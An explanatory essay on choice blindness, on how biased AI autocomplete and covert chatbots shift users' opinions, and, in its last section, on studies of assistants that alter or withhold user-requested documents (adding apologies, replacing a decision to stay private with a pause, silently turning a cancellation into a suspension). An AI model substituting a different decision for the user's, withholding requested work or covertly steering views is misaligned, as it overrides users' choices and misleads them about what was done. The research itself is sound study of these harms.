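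### Moving political answers across the midpoint

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) compared confirming a false answer with arguing for it. The first experiment had 140 participants, and the second, which repeated it with some extra measures, had 232. Participants marked on a line from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with 12 statements about health care, education and the environment, and rated their confidence in each answer. One statement was that the state should take back control of schools from local authorities.

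An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. The tablet had moved two of the four across the midpoint, to between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85. One group only confirmed their answers by reading each statement aloud and saying where their mark was, whether this meant they agreed, and how strongly. The other group did the same and also explained why they held each view. The experimenter did not argue with their reasons. Anyone who disagreed with a mark could change it.

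A few minutes later, everyone filled in a paper questionnaire that included the same four statements. They rated the statements again about a week later, and the researchers revealed the swaps only after that.

Participants accepted 51.6% of the swaps in the first experiment and 49.6% in the second. The tablet chose at random which answers to move, so the fairest test of whether the swaps changed people's views is to compare all the swapped answers with all the unswapped ones. When people in the first experiment rated the statements again that day, their unswapped answers had weakened by about one point. Their swapped answers had moved 12.8 points further toward the false answer than the unswapped ones had. The difference in the second experiment was 12.1 points. A week later, the differences had shrunk to 4.6 and 7.3 points.

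Those averages look modest partly because they include the half of the swaps that people corrected. They are also small compared with ordinary fluctuation. In an earlier report on the same 140 people, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, Sivén, Strandberg and colleagues (2016) found that unswapped answers differed from the originals by about 7.5 points on the same day, counting movement in either direction. After a week, the swaps had moved answers by a similar amount or less, but consistently toward the false answer.

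The shifts were much larger for the swaps that people accepted. When the researchers analyzed both experiments together, they found the following approximate shifts toward the false answer, in points on the 100-point scale.

| What the participant did | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the swap and only confirmed it | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted the swap and argued for it | 30 | 20 |
| Corrected the swap, confirming group | 3 | 2 |
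| Corrected the swap, arguing group | 4 | 2 |

Many of these people ended up on the other side of the issue. On the same day, 73% of accepted swapped answers in the first experiment and 67% in the second had crossed the midpoint. A week later, 41% and 47% were still across it, compared with 12% and 17% of unswapped answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the swaps, because people tended to accept them on issues where they had started closer to the middle, so more of those answers would have crossed by chance.

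### Why arguing went with a larger shift

The researchers controlled which answers were swapped and which participants had to give arguments, but participants decided which swaps to accept, so acceptance was not random. In the first experiment, their average confidence in their original answers had been 56 out of 100 where they accepted the swap and 70 where they corrected it. In the second, the averages were 58 and 77. Views that people hold with less confidence might change more even without a swap.

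A rough calculation suggests that the same-day shift in the first experiment is mostly an effect of the swaps, and that loosely held views can't account for much of it. If correcting a swap leaves a person's view unchanged, the 12.8-point average shift must come entirely from the 51.6% of swaps that people accepted. That would be about 25 points per accepted swap, close to the roughly 24 points the researchers measured.

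The comparison between arguing and confirming has a similar problem. People who had to argue corrected about 55% of the swaps, compared with about 45% for those who only had to confirm. Looking for reasons may have made some of the people who argued realize that they disagreed. The uncorrected swaps may therefore have been on issues where people's views were especially easy to change, which would make arguing seem to change views more than it did.

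Out of every 100 swaps, the confirming group accepted about 55 and moved 20 points on average on those, while the arguing group accepted about 45 and moved 30. Suppose that arguing only helped people catch ten swaps they would otherwise have accepted, and that those ten would not have changed their views at all. Without those ten, the confirming group's average would rise to only about 24 points, which leaves more than half of the 10-point gap unexplained. Arguing itself therefore probably did move people's views further. The calculation would fail if arguing also led some people to accept swaps they would otherwise have corrected, for instance because they found a good reason and stopped doubting the answer.

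Arguing had a much smaller effect when averaged over all swaps, accepted or not. In each experiment, the arguing group moved about three points more than the confirming group on the same day, and neither difference was statistically significant. Strandberg and colleagues write in their abstract that the effect was "considerably larger" in the arguing group, but this is true only of the accepted swaps. Having to give reasons seems to have helped some people notice the false answer and moved others further toward it.

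It is less clear why arguing changes people's views. In the second experiment, explanations lasted from 36 to 255 seconds, and people who talked longer about an accepted swap did not shift more. Strandberg suggests that committing oneself aloud may matter more than the number of arguments. But the confirming group also stated its position aloud to the experimenter, so any extra commitment among those who explained would have to come from giving reasons.

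Among people who eventually corrected the swap, those who gave longer explanations tended to shift their views more. The researchers had noticed that some of these people began defending the false answer before correcting it, and suggest that even this much arguing can influence a view. However, the explanation times also included the time taken to enter a new mark, and people who were torn about an issue may have both talked longer and shifted more.

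The 20-point shift in the confirming group fits self-perception theory well, since those people gave no arguments. It also fits a simpler explanation based on memory. By the second questionnaire, people remembered both their original answer and the mark the experimenter had shown them. If they gave the two equal weight, their new answer would fall halfway between them, and Strandberg and colleagues find that the same-day shifts are roughly that size. They regard this as a reasonable way to treat conflicting evidence about oneself. The extra shift from arguing could mean that the arguments persuaded people, or that giving them made the false answer easier to remember.

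The follow-up questionnaires collected ratings but no reasons, so they can't show whether people sincerely endorsed the arguments they had given. Similarly, the employee might still favor fund B a week later without remembering anything about fees.

### Later choices, votes and memories

Other experiments have tested for effects on later choices, voting intentions and memories. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) had 32 people in Singapore choose between faces on a computer and type reasons for some of their choices. Participants later rated each face individually, and 25 of them rated the faces again online. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and then altered their written answers about what had happened.

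In a Swedish study published in 2013, Lars Hall and colleagues altered people's answers on political issues, weeks before a general election, so that the answers went against the side they usually supported. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted the method for Argentina's 2015 presidential runoff. In a 2012 study, Tali Sharot and colleagues convinced people that they had unconsciously chosen between holiday destinations, when they had not really made a choice.

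| Study | False record | Later measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat-choice face experiment, 2013 | Preferred face | Second choice between the same faces | People returned to their original face less than half as often after an undetected swap |
| Taya and colleagues | Preferred face | Ratings about 6 minutes and 16 days later | Ratings moved toward the false choice at first, with no effect at 16 days |
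| Sharot and colleagues, 2012 | Choice of holiday | Ratings two to three years later | The effect was still present |
| Hall and colleagues, 2013 | Political opinions | Voting intention, same session | Almost half of the participants moved toward the false answers |
| Rieznik and colleagues | Political opinions | Voting intention, same session | Nobody changed in person, and there was no significant effect online |
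| Stille and colleagues | Memory of a film | Second questionnaire, same session | Memory reports moved toward the false answer for 68% of accepted swaps |

Taya and colleagues raise a problem with the earlier face experiments. People in those experiments rated the two faces right after explaining their choice, always starting with the face they had supposedly chosen. Anyone who gave the first face the higher rating to save effort would have seemed to prefer it. In the 2013 experiment, people also rated the faces later in random order, but they may have been repeating their first ratings. Taya and colleagues avoided this by collecting all the ratings after people had made all their choices.

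They found a smaller effect. When people made an ordinary choice without explaining it, they rated the chosen face 0.68 standard deviations above the other. The gap was 0.91 after they explained a real choice and 0.38 after they explained a swapped one. So explaining a swapped face narrowed the gap, but on average people still preferred the face they had originally picked. On average, people rated the rejected face higher in 23.8% of swapped pairs and 14.6% of other pairs, but this difference was not statistically significant.

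Vogel's thesis includes an online face experiment with 200 people. Half were warned that the computer would sometimes show them the wrong face, and were asked to catch it. They still missed 24% of the swaps, while the unwarned half missed 58%. In both groups, people who had missed a swap were more likely to pick the swapped-in face when they chose again. The warned participants had no reason to play along with a swap out of politeness, although they may have missed swaps mostly where they had little preference to begin with.

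The effect that Taya and colleagues found had disappeared by the follow-up, but it is hard to say why. They had told participants about the swaps at the end of the first session, so the false preference may have faded with time, or people may have dropped it because they learned the truth. Strandberg and colleagues kept the swaps secret until after the last questionnaire, and their effect lasted a week. Researchers could test the two explanations by telling half of the participants about the swaps early and comparing the groups later. The result would also suggest what the employee would do on seeing the log of her original instruction.

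The holiday study found a much longer-lasting effect, but its participants had no real choice to remember. According to Sivén and colleagues, the participants believed that subliminal information had guided their decisions. The result is evidence that falsely believing one chose something can affect preferences for years, but it is weaker evidence on whether such a belief can keep overriding a choice the person did make.

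The voting results conflict more directly. In Sweden, people corrected only 22% of the altered answers. In Buenos Aires, trained magicians altered the answers of 56 people on the street, who caught 40% of the swaps they had to explain. The magicians then added up the answers, which now made each person appear to side with the candidate they opposed. No one who had favored a candidate switched. Afterward, people said they had strong feelings against the other side, or that the questions had missed what they believed.

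A total of 3,106 people completed the Argentine survey online. The website moved two answers for each person in the main group, then told them that a complex algorithm had matched them with the rival candidate. Voting intentions changed for 5% of that group and for 3.9% of the people whose answers were left alone, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the online swaps were weak because they moved each answer only just past the midpoint.

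The countries may differ because Argentina's runoff was a bitter contest between two candidates. A voter could accept that she agreed with a few of the other side's policies and still have plenty of reasons to oppose its candidate. American results also show that people can defend a false answer fluently without changing their minds about the larger question. Before the 2016 election, Strandberg and his coauthors altered participants' ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as trustworthiness, so that the participants looked undecided. Most found reasons for their apparent moderation. "I guess I fall somewhere in the middle," said one Trump supporter. Yet their overall ratings of the candidates did not differ from those of people whose ratings had not been altered.

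People in the online survey in Argentina also rated their confidence in the answers they saw. Their average confidence was 74.2 out of 100 for swapped answers they let stand, and 80.4 for unswapped answers at about the same place on the scale. Rieznik and colleagues call this the "unconscious detection of self-deception", but some people may have consciously noticed that the answer was off and not bothered to change it. In either case, people can be slightly less confident in a swapped answer they accept, even though the explanations in the face experiment sounded no less certain after a swap.

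Memories of events are a harder test in one respect, because the answers can be factually wrong. After the kidnapping film, Stille and colleagues had people mark on a line how far they agreed with statements such as "The older man wears glasses". They then altered three of each person's answers with removable stickers and asked the person to explain them. Participants corrected 61% of the alterations, usually saying that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line. But 64% of the new marks were closer to the false answer than the original marks had been, and the marks moved by an average of about eight millimeters on a 96-millimeter line.

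Immediately after the discussion, participants filled in a second questionnaire about what they remembered from the film. Their answers had changed in the direction of the swap for 68% of the accepted alterations, while only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. Because the discussion had just ended, people may have been repeating what they had said in it. A move from "no" to "don't know" also counted as a change toward a false "yes", so some participants may have lost confidence in a true memory without gaining a false one.

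## How AI writing suggestions become a user's own reasons

In the swap experiments, people had to think of their own reasons for an answer that someone had secretly changed. A writing assistant can supply the reason without changing the decision. Suppose the employee really does pick fund A because a colleague did, and the pension form asks her why. She types "I chose this fund because" and pauses. The assistant suggests "its fees are lower than those of similar funds". That is true, and she has nothing against low fees, so she accepts it. Her answer now contains an AI-supplied rationale. She knows at the time that the assistant suggested it, but by next week she may have forgotten that, and she may have come to care about fees.

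Researchers have mostly studied how AI writing suggestions affect opinions on public issues, not explanations of personal choices. In an early experiment, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people whose AI assistant suggested text favoring one side were twice as likely to argue for that side as people who had no AI help. They were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

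### How a suggestion gets into the text

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while people write with an AI assistant. They asked 19 people the same question about social media and gave each an assistant that was either positive or critical about social media. Whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, the assistant suggested a continuation at the cursor. Right after finishing, each participant watched a replay of the session with an interviewer, who stopped it at important moments and asked what they had been thinking. The researchers also analyzed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch's experiment.

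The suggestions interrupted people just as they were working out what to say. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant complained. Deciding whether they agreed with a finished sentence was also easier than writing one. In the logs, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one, partly because they spent so much time reading suggestions.

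Most participants accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, and some accepted sentences that merely didn't contradict what they had planned to say. One came to trust the assistant enough to press tab without reading to the end. Another had meant to focus on the benefits of social media but kept accepting criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong".

People then shortened the suggested text, changed words and added examples from their lives, but they usually kept the main idea. One participant accepted two general sentences about the benefits of social media and then felt they needed support. "I wanted to elaborate on 'why' I said it," this person explained, and went on to describe a personal experience. This resembles what people do after a swap, when they look for reasons to support a position someone else has given them, but this writer had seen the assistant produce the sentences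 and agreed with them.

Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One argued that the assistant hadn't influenced them, since they had rejected some of its suggestions. But people could only judge the ideas the assistant suggested. If it gives a writer five real problems with social media and no benefits, she can agree with all five and write a one-sided essay that contains nothing she thinks is false.

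In the logs, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text that people wrote with it. The odds that an essay mentioned a topic were about four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when Bhat and colleagues counted only the words people had typed themselves.

Some of this connection would exist even if the suggestions had no influence, because the assistant continues what the writer has already typed. Someone writing about addiction will get more suggestions about addiction. However, people with the positive assistant also wrote about different topics from people with the critical one. Prior interests are unlikely to explain this, since the experimenters decided who got which assistant. Both assistants ran on a GPT-3 model that the researchers had made strongly opinionated,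 so a more neutral tool may steer people less.

### Approving text that overstates an opinion

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested how carefully people check AI-written text before it goes out under their name. Their five studies involved 2,939 writers, including 1,501 in the main study. Each writer in the main study gave an opinion on three British political proposals by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list or the writer's own paragraph, and the researchers asked the writer to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

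People edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. In just over half of those, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than the paragraph they had just written.

The researchers then showed the paragraphs to other people without saying who or what had written them. When the writers had used AI, readers rated their opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and rated the writers as 7.8 points more confident. Most writers did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. On average, they rated the acceptability of this at 35 out of 100.

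Perhaps writers don't notice the exaggeration, or perhaps they accept it because the text is clearer. Röttger and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with 669 new writers. They warned some of the writers about unwelcome changes, such as AI's tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it, so the researchers doubt that ignorance is the explanation. But writers who have been warned that AI tends to exaggerate may still approve a paragraph without noticing that it does, especially when the difference averages less than five points.

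There is better evidence that people accept exaggeration for the sake of other qualities. In a further study, the researchers generated several paragraphs for each writer and used reward models trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's own position. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but the writers also came across as less clear and confident, and people preferred the AI's text in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

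These studies measured how readers saw the writers, so they can't show whether the writers adopted the stronger opinion they had approved or just thought the AI had expressed their existing opinion well.

### How far opinions move

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants, that measured people's attitudes after they wrote with a biased assistant. Dolan (2026) describes the method in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. Some had no help. Others saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words each, from a model the researchers had instructed to favor testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before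 writing but got no suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, which made it harder to guess the study's purpose.

On a five-point scale, people who had used the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. Its suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the shift. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the shift to people putting the biased views into their own writing.

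That explanation has to account for the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested text, because their opinions shifted too. They probably didn't already agree with the assistant, since people who did would have had less reason to reject everything it offered. But they may have used its ideas in their own words. In Bhat and colleagues' logs, writers typed more about topics they had seen in suggestions, and some of the writers interviewed wrote about a suggested topic to argue against it. Reading the suggestions while thinking about the issue may also be enough to shift people's opinions.

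In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant began an answer about the death penalty with "In my view", and the assistant continued that it should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved toward its position, while the opinions of those who wrote without it did not change.

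About three-quarters of the participants with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Their judgment of the suggestions is understandable, because reasonable people make the Eighth Amendment argument, and a writer who sees only that side's arguments can find each of them sensible. To notice the bias, she would have to think of the arguments missing from the suggestions.

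### Whether the writers mean it

The survey gives some evidence that people were sincere. They answered it after the writing task, and most believed the assistant had not swayed them, so they probably did not think the opinions they reported were the AI's. But they had just finished an essay and may also have wanted to be consistent with it.

The survey asked people for their opinions but not their reasons, so it can't show whether anyone kept the suggested arguments. The researchers could find out by asking people to explain their views later, without the assistant, and checking whether they mention the Eighth Amendment.

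Part of the second experiment comes close to testing whether people keep a view after learning where it came from. Immediately after the writing task, the researchers told some participants that the assistant had been biased. Their opinions had shifted as much as everyone else's. However, they had not learned which of their thoughts had started as suggestions, so to correct for the bias, they would have had to work out what they would have thought without the assistant. The employee would have an easier task if someone showed her a log in which the words about fees appeared as a suggestion she had accepted.

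The largest gap in the evidence is whether the shift lasts even until the next day, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. The half-point shift is about an eighth of the distance between the ends of a five-point scale. Swapping people's political answers had an average same-day effect of about the same proportion of its scale, and that effect shrank by between two-fifths and two-thirds within a week. The experiments differ too much to predict that autocomplete effects would fade at the same rate, but a large drop is plausible.

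Influence from AI conversations can last longer. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes experiments in which a chatbot tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. People were less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days afterward, but the researchers found no sign that a chatbot could strengthen beliefs. Losing confidence in a belief is also different from adopting a reason someone else suggested.

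How long the effect lasts may depend on what causes it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not distinguish between cognitive dissonance, self-perception and "biased scanning", in which writing about one side makes its arguments come to mind more easily. All three could help explain why arguing for a swapped answer is associated with a larger shift in opinion than confirming it. Biased scanning fits the results for people who accepted no suggested text better than self-perception does, because those people had less biased writing from which to infer their opinions. If biased scanning is the main cause, the shift might fade as the arguments become harder to recall, unless people write about the issue again.

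### Why warnings fail with autocomplete

Williams-Ceci and colleagues had expected warnings to help, since similar ones have worked against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some people before the writing task and others after it. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Telling people about a chatbot's persuasive aim before a conversation has had mixed results. In the experiments on conspiracy beliefs in *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. But a general warning offered some protection in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some people first saw a more detailed card that gave the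 chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested, whereas a simple label had little effect.

The card told people what position to expect, so they could discount arguments for it. A general warning gives a writer less information. She already checks each suggestion by asking whether she agrees with it, and if told to be careful, she may just ask that again. The sentence about low fees would pass, because it is true and she likes low fees. A warning would not remind her that she chose the fund because of her colleague. None of these experiments tested this explanation, but researchers could by showing the assistant's exact instructions beside its suggestions. Williams-Ceci also wonders whether a warning has to appear while someone is writing.

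Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine". If the employee did the same, she would have a written record that she followed her colleague's choice, but she would not necessarily prefer that explanation. Everyone in the main study by Röttger and colleagues wrote down their own reasons first, and they still preferred the AI's paragraph most of the time.

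### Remembering whose idea it was

When the employee pressed tab, she knew that the assistant had suggested the words about fees. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether people still know such things a week later. The researchers asked 184 people for five short ideas on each of eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For half of the problems, participants had to copy their ideas from a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again with the chatbot half of the time.

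About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often participants were right.

| Who came up with the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
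| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |

With only two possible answers, guessing would have been right half the time. When people had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they did worse, claiming the idea as their own in about 62% of cases. They also overestimated how well they had done.

People also gave the chatbot credit for their own ideas, attributing 36% of them to it when it had written the sentence. Zindulka and colleagues showed them only the sentences, not the original ideas. People probably judged whether a sentence sounded like something they would write, then assumed that whoever wrote it also came up with the idea. That would fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory of how people explain their choices.

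If so, rewriting a suggestion removes the clue that people later rely on. Suppose the employee changes the assistant's words to "I'm fed up with paying fees, my bank charges me for everything". The sentence now sounds like her and mentions something that happened to her. When she rereads it a month later, she has little reason to suspect that the point about fees came from an assistant. The participants in *Reactive Writers* similarly added their own experiences to suggested ideas they had accepted.

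A pension choice may be easier to remember than a list of ideas about plastic waste, because the employee has a stake in it and talked to her colleague about it. Forgetting where a reason came from also doesn't make it sincere. She could forget the source and stop caring about fees, or remember the source and decide that the reason is a good one. But if she has forgotten, she can't easily correct the record when someone asks why she chose the fund.

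### Eight weeks of covert argument

An experiment with everyday chatbot use found a far smaller effect than the autocomplete studies did. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

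Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a two-answer question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The autocomplete suggestions shifted answers by nearly half a point on the five-point scale. If those answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which would not be unusual, the shift was a little under 0.4 standard deviations. By this rough estimate, it was about as large as the effect of the open conversation and about ten times as large as the effect of eight weeks of covert argument, even though the autocomplete suggestions were also covert.

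The most likely explanation is that the autocomplete experiments made people think more about the issue. Everyone had to write an essay on it, with suggestions appearing as they wrote. The covert chatbot had to wait for its user to bring up the policy, and few people are likely to discuss one economic policy with a chatbot very often. If it rarely came up, we can learn little from the result about how persuasive each covert argument was, but a lot about how much such a chatbot would change opinions in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Experiments that tell people what to write about may overstate the effect of AI suggestions for the same reason.

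The act of writing may also influence people's views. A person who reads a remark about tax policy in an answer about something else can ignore it, but an essay writer has to take a position and find support for it. Autocomplete had a stronger effect than a list of arguments, which is some evidence for this explanation.

Two other differences could contribute. The covert chatbot always argued against what the person already thought, whereas the writing assistants took the same side on a topic regardless of who was writing. Some writers probably had no firm view or already leaned the assistant's way, which would have made its suggestions easy to accept. The autocomplete experiments also measured opinions soon after the writing task, while some of the chatbot's arguments may have come weeks before the final survey, leaving time for their effects to fade.

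The open conversation worked even though people could tell that the AI was trying to persuade them, and much of its effect probably came from the amount of information the AI could supply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat skilled human persuaders largely by giving people more information more quickly. After coaching, the humans could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that presented relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much as one that did try, but an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did much worse.

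Researchers could test the role of writing by giving two groups the same covert chatbot for eight weeks and asking one group to use it every Friday to write a short paragraph about the policy. A third group could write the paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, to show the effect of writing without the covert arguments. The employee is more like the people writing on Fridays, because the pension form raises the subject and requires an answer. But she fills it in only once and may never have a reason to think about her answer again.

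## When an assistant carries out a different decision from the one it was given

An autocomplete tool can suggest a reason for the employee's choice of fund A without changing that choice, but an assistant that files the form for her can change the choice itself. This makes delegated work the closest everyday counterpart of the swap in choice blindness experiments. The user makes a decision, the assistant writes a letter or places an order that carries out a different one, and the user approves it. Artifact substitution occurs when an assistant delivers the kind of document the user requested but writes a different decision into it, such as a pension form that names fund B instead of fund A. Faithful enactment means that the completed action carries out the decision the user gave the assistant.

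A user can usually read a letter the assistant drafted for as long as she likes before sending it, unlike someone handed the wrong photograph. But she also has less reason to read it closely, because she asked for a letter and received one.

### Letters that changed the user's decision

In Wei Yang's simulations for *When History Overrides Intent*, an executive and a model spent ten rounds discussing the removal of Alex, a senior technical employee, four months earlier. In some conversations, the executive stayed sure that removing Alex was right or wavered, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others, the executive came to see the removal as a mistake, then asked for an announcement that the company would look for a replacement from outside.

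Six models each went through 45 of these conversations. They delivered 197 of the 270 documents and refused or put off writing the other 73. In 71 of the 197 (36%), the model made changes the executive had not requested. Most of these documents kept the central decision but softened the message around it. DeepSeek V4-Pro changed 28 of its 29 letters to Alex, nearly always by adding an apology, self-blame or conciliatory language. An executive who sends such a letter rehires Alex as planned, but also admits to a fault she may not think she committed.

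In a second scenario, a founder worked through the concerns about taking a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of the 90 responses provided an email that conveyed this decision. In 45, the model did not provide the email, and in 36 it wrote one that replaced the founder's decision with a pause, a delay or a plan to resume the stock market listing later.

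| Model | Alex documents delivered, of 45 | Delivered with unrequested changes | Board emails that stated the decision, of 15 | Board emails with a different decision | Board emails withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
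| GPT-5.5 (Alex), GPT-5.4 (board) | 45 | 9 | 0 | 13 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 wrote everything the executive wanted, but GPT-5.4 replaced the founder's decision in 13 of 15 emails. Counting only whether a document was delivered would hide those replacements and make the GPT models look the most obedient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote none of the board emails, which is less helpful, but the founder knows that the board hasn't heard the news.

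The earlier conversation caused the refusals. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests about Alex with no history, they delivered all 130 documents. But that comparison counted deliveries, so it can't show whether the history also caused the unrequested changes. DeepSeek might apologize in any letter that invites a dismissed employee back, and it changed only one of its 15 announcements. The figure of 71 also depends on what counts as softening. Two AI judges disagreed about 30 of the 197 documents, and Yang settled those cases. In the board scenario, the founder reached the decision during the conversation, so the models may have treated it as less final than it was.

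A model can also hold a view about the user's past without acting on it. When the executive later invited the models' opinions, they gave a position based on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 cases. GPT-5.5 delivered every document and then gave such a position every time.

Sometimes the user wants an assistant to hold to an earlier instruction. Yang collected public reports, including one from a programmer who wanted to learn a project's architecture and told an assistant at the start never to supply complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. The executive and the founder had set no such rule.

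### What people did with the wrong letter

To find out whether people would send a substituted document, Yang recruited 360 American adults in July 2026 and put them in charge of an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They ranked their reasons for supporting it, then worked with an AI assistant, whose replies Yang had scripted, on a letter recommending it to six potential investors. In the story, the startup's lead investor pulled out $6,000 sixteen days later. All 360 participants chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

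The assistant wrote the cancellation letter for 60 people. For another 60, it wrote a letter that suspended the investment and kept it pending, with nothing to indicate the change. Participants saw the full letter in the chat and could send it, request changes or hold it. Those who pointed out that the letter should announce an exit got a true cancellation, while those who asked only for a different tone or wording got a revised suspension letter.

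Of the 60 people given the suspension letter, 45 sent it, seven sent a true cancellation and eight sent nothing. The share who sent any letter was 86.7%, almost the same as the 88.3% when the assistant obeyed, but the share who carried out their own decision fell from 88.3% to 11.7%. A company that tracked only whether users finished their tasks would miss this drop. Yang left out 125 people who took part during a platform fault, when completion times were unusually short, but including them hardly changes these results.

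Participants then reported what they wanted to happen to the investment. Of the 45 who had sent the suspension letter, 34 said they wanted it suspended and 11 said they still wanted it cancelled. Those 11 had sent a letter that contradicted both the statement they signed beforehand and the answer they gave afterward. The 34 look more like people who accept a swapped face and then prefer it.

### How much of the change came from the letter

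Many of the 34 might have ended up wanting suspension anyway. Among the people whose assistant obeyed, 26 of 60 (43.3%) also went back to suspension. In the substitution group, 42 of 60 (70.0%) did, including eight who had not sent the suspension letter. Yang assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference of about 27 percentage points, or 16 people in 60, is the best estimate of what the substitution added. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be from about 10 to 44 points.

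If the same baseline of 43.3% applied to the 45 senders, about 20 of them would have come round to suspension without the letter, so the letter would account for only about 14 of the 34 who did. This is a rough estimate, because people who already had doubts may have been more willing to send the letter.

| What the assistant did | People | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing | Wanted suspension afterward |
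|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 60 | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Wrote a suspension without saying so | 60 | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Asked whether the person wanted its view | 61 | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 57.4% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 60 | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Questioned it by citing the person's own top reason | 62 | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
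| Openly opposed acting at once | 57 | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% | 59.6% |

Open objections also left more people wanting suspension, and the study was too small to show that the hidden substitution changed more minds than a general challenge did. The effects differed more clearly in what people sent, since objections led many to send nothing but nobody who heard one sent a letter they had not asked for.

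Only seven of the 60 people in the baseline group sent no letter, so at least 19 of the 26 who said they wanted suspension had just sent a cancellation. People's final answers could therefore contradict their letters even when the assistant did as they asked. Some may have regretted canceling. Others may not have seen the two options as opposites, since most participants had signed a statement that blamed a change in funding priorities, and someone who leaves for that reason might be willing to return when money allows. So the 11 mismatches in the substitution group don't clearly prove that 11 people were fooled.

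### Missing the change, accepting it or changing one's mind

Someone who sent the suspension letter may not have noticed that it said the wrong thing. She may have noticed and decided that a suspension was good enough, or that an imaginary investment wasn't worth correcting again. Or she may have changed her mind before the letter appeared, while reading it or after sending it. Yang asked what people wanted only once, after they had acted, so any of these could produce the same letter and the same answer.

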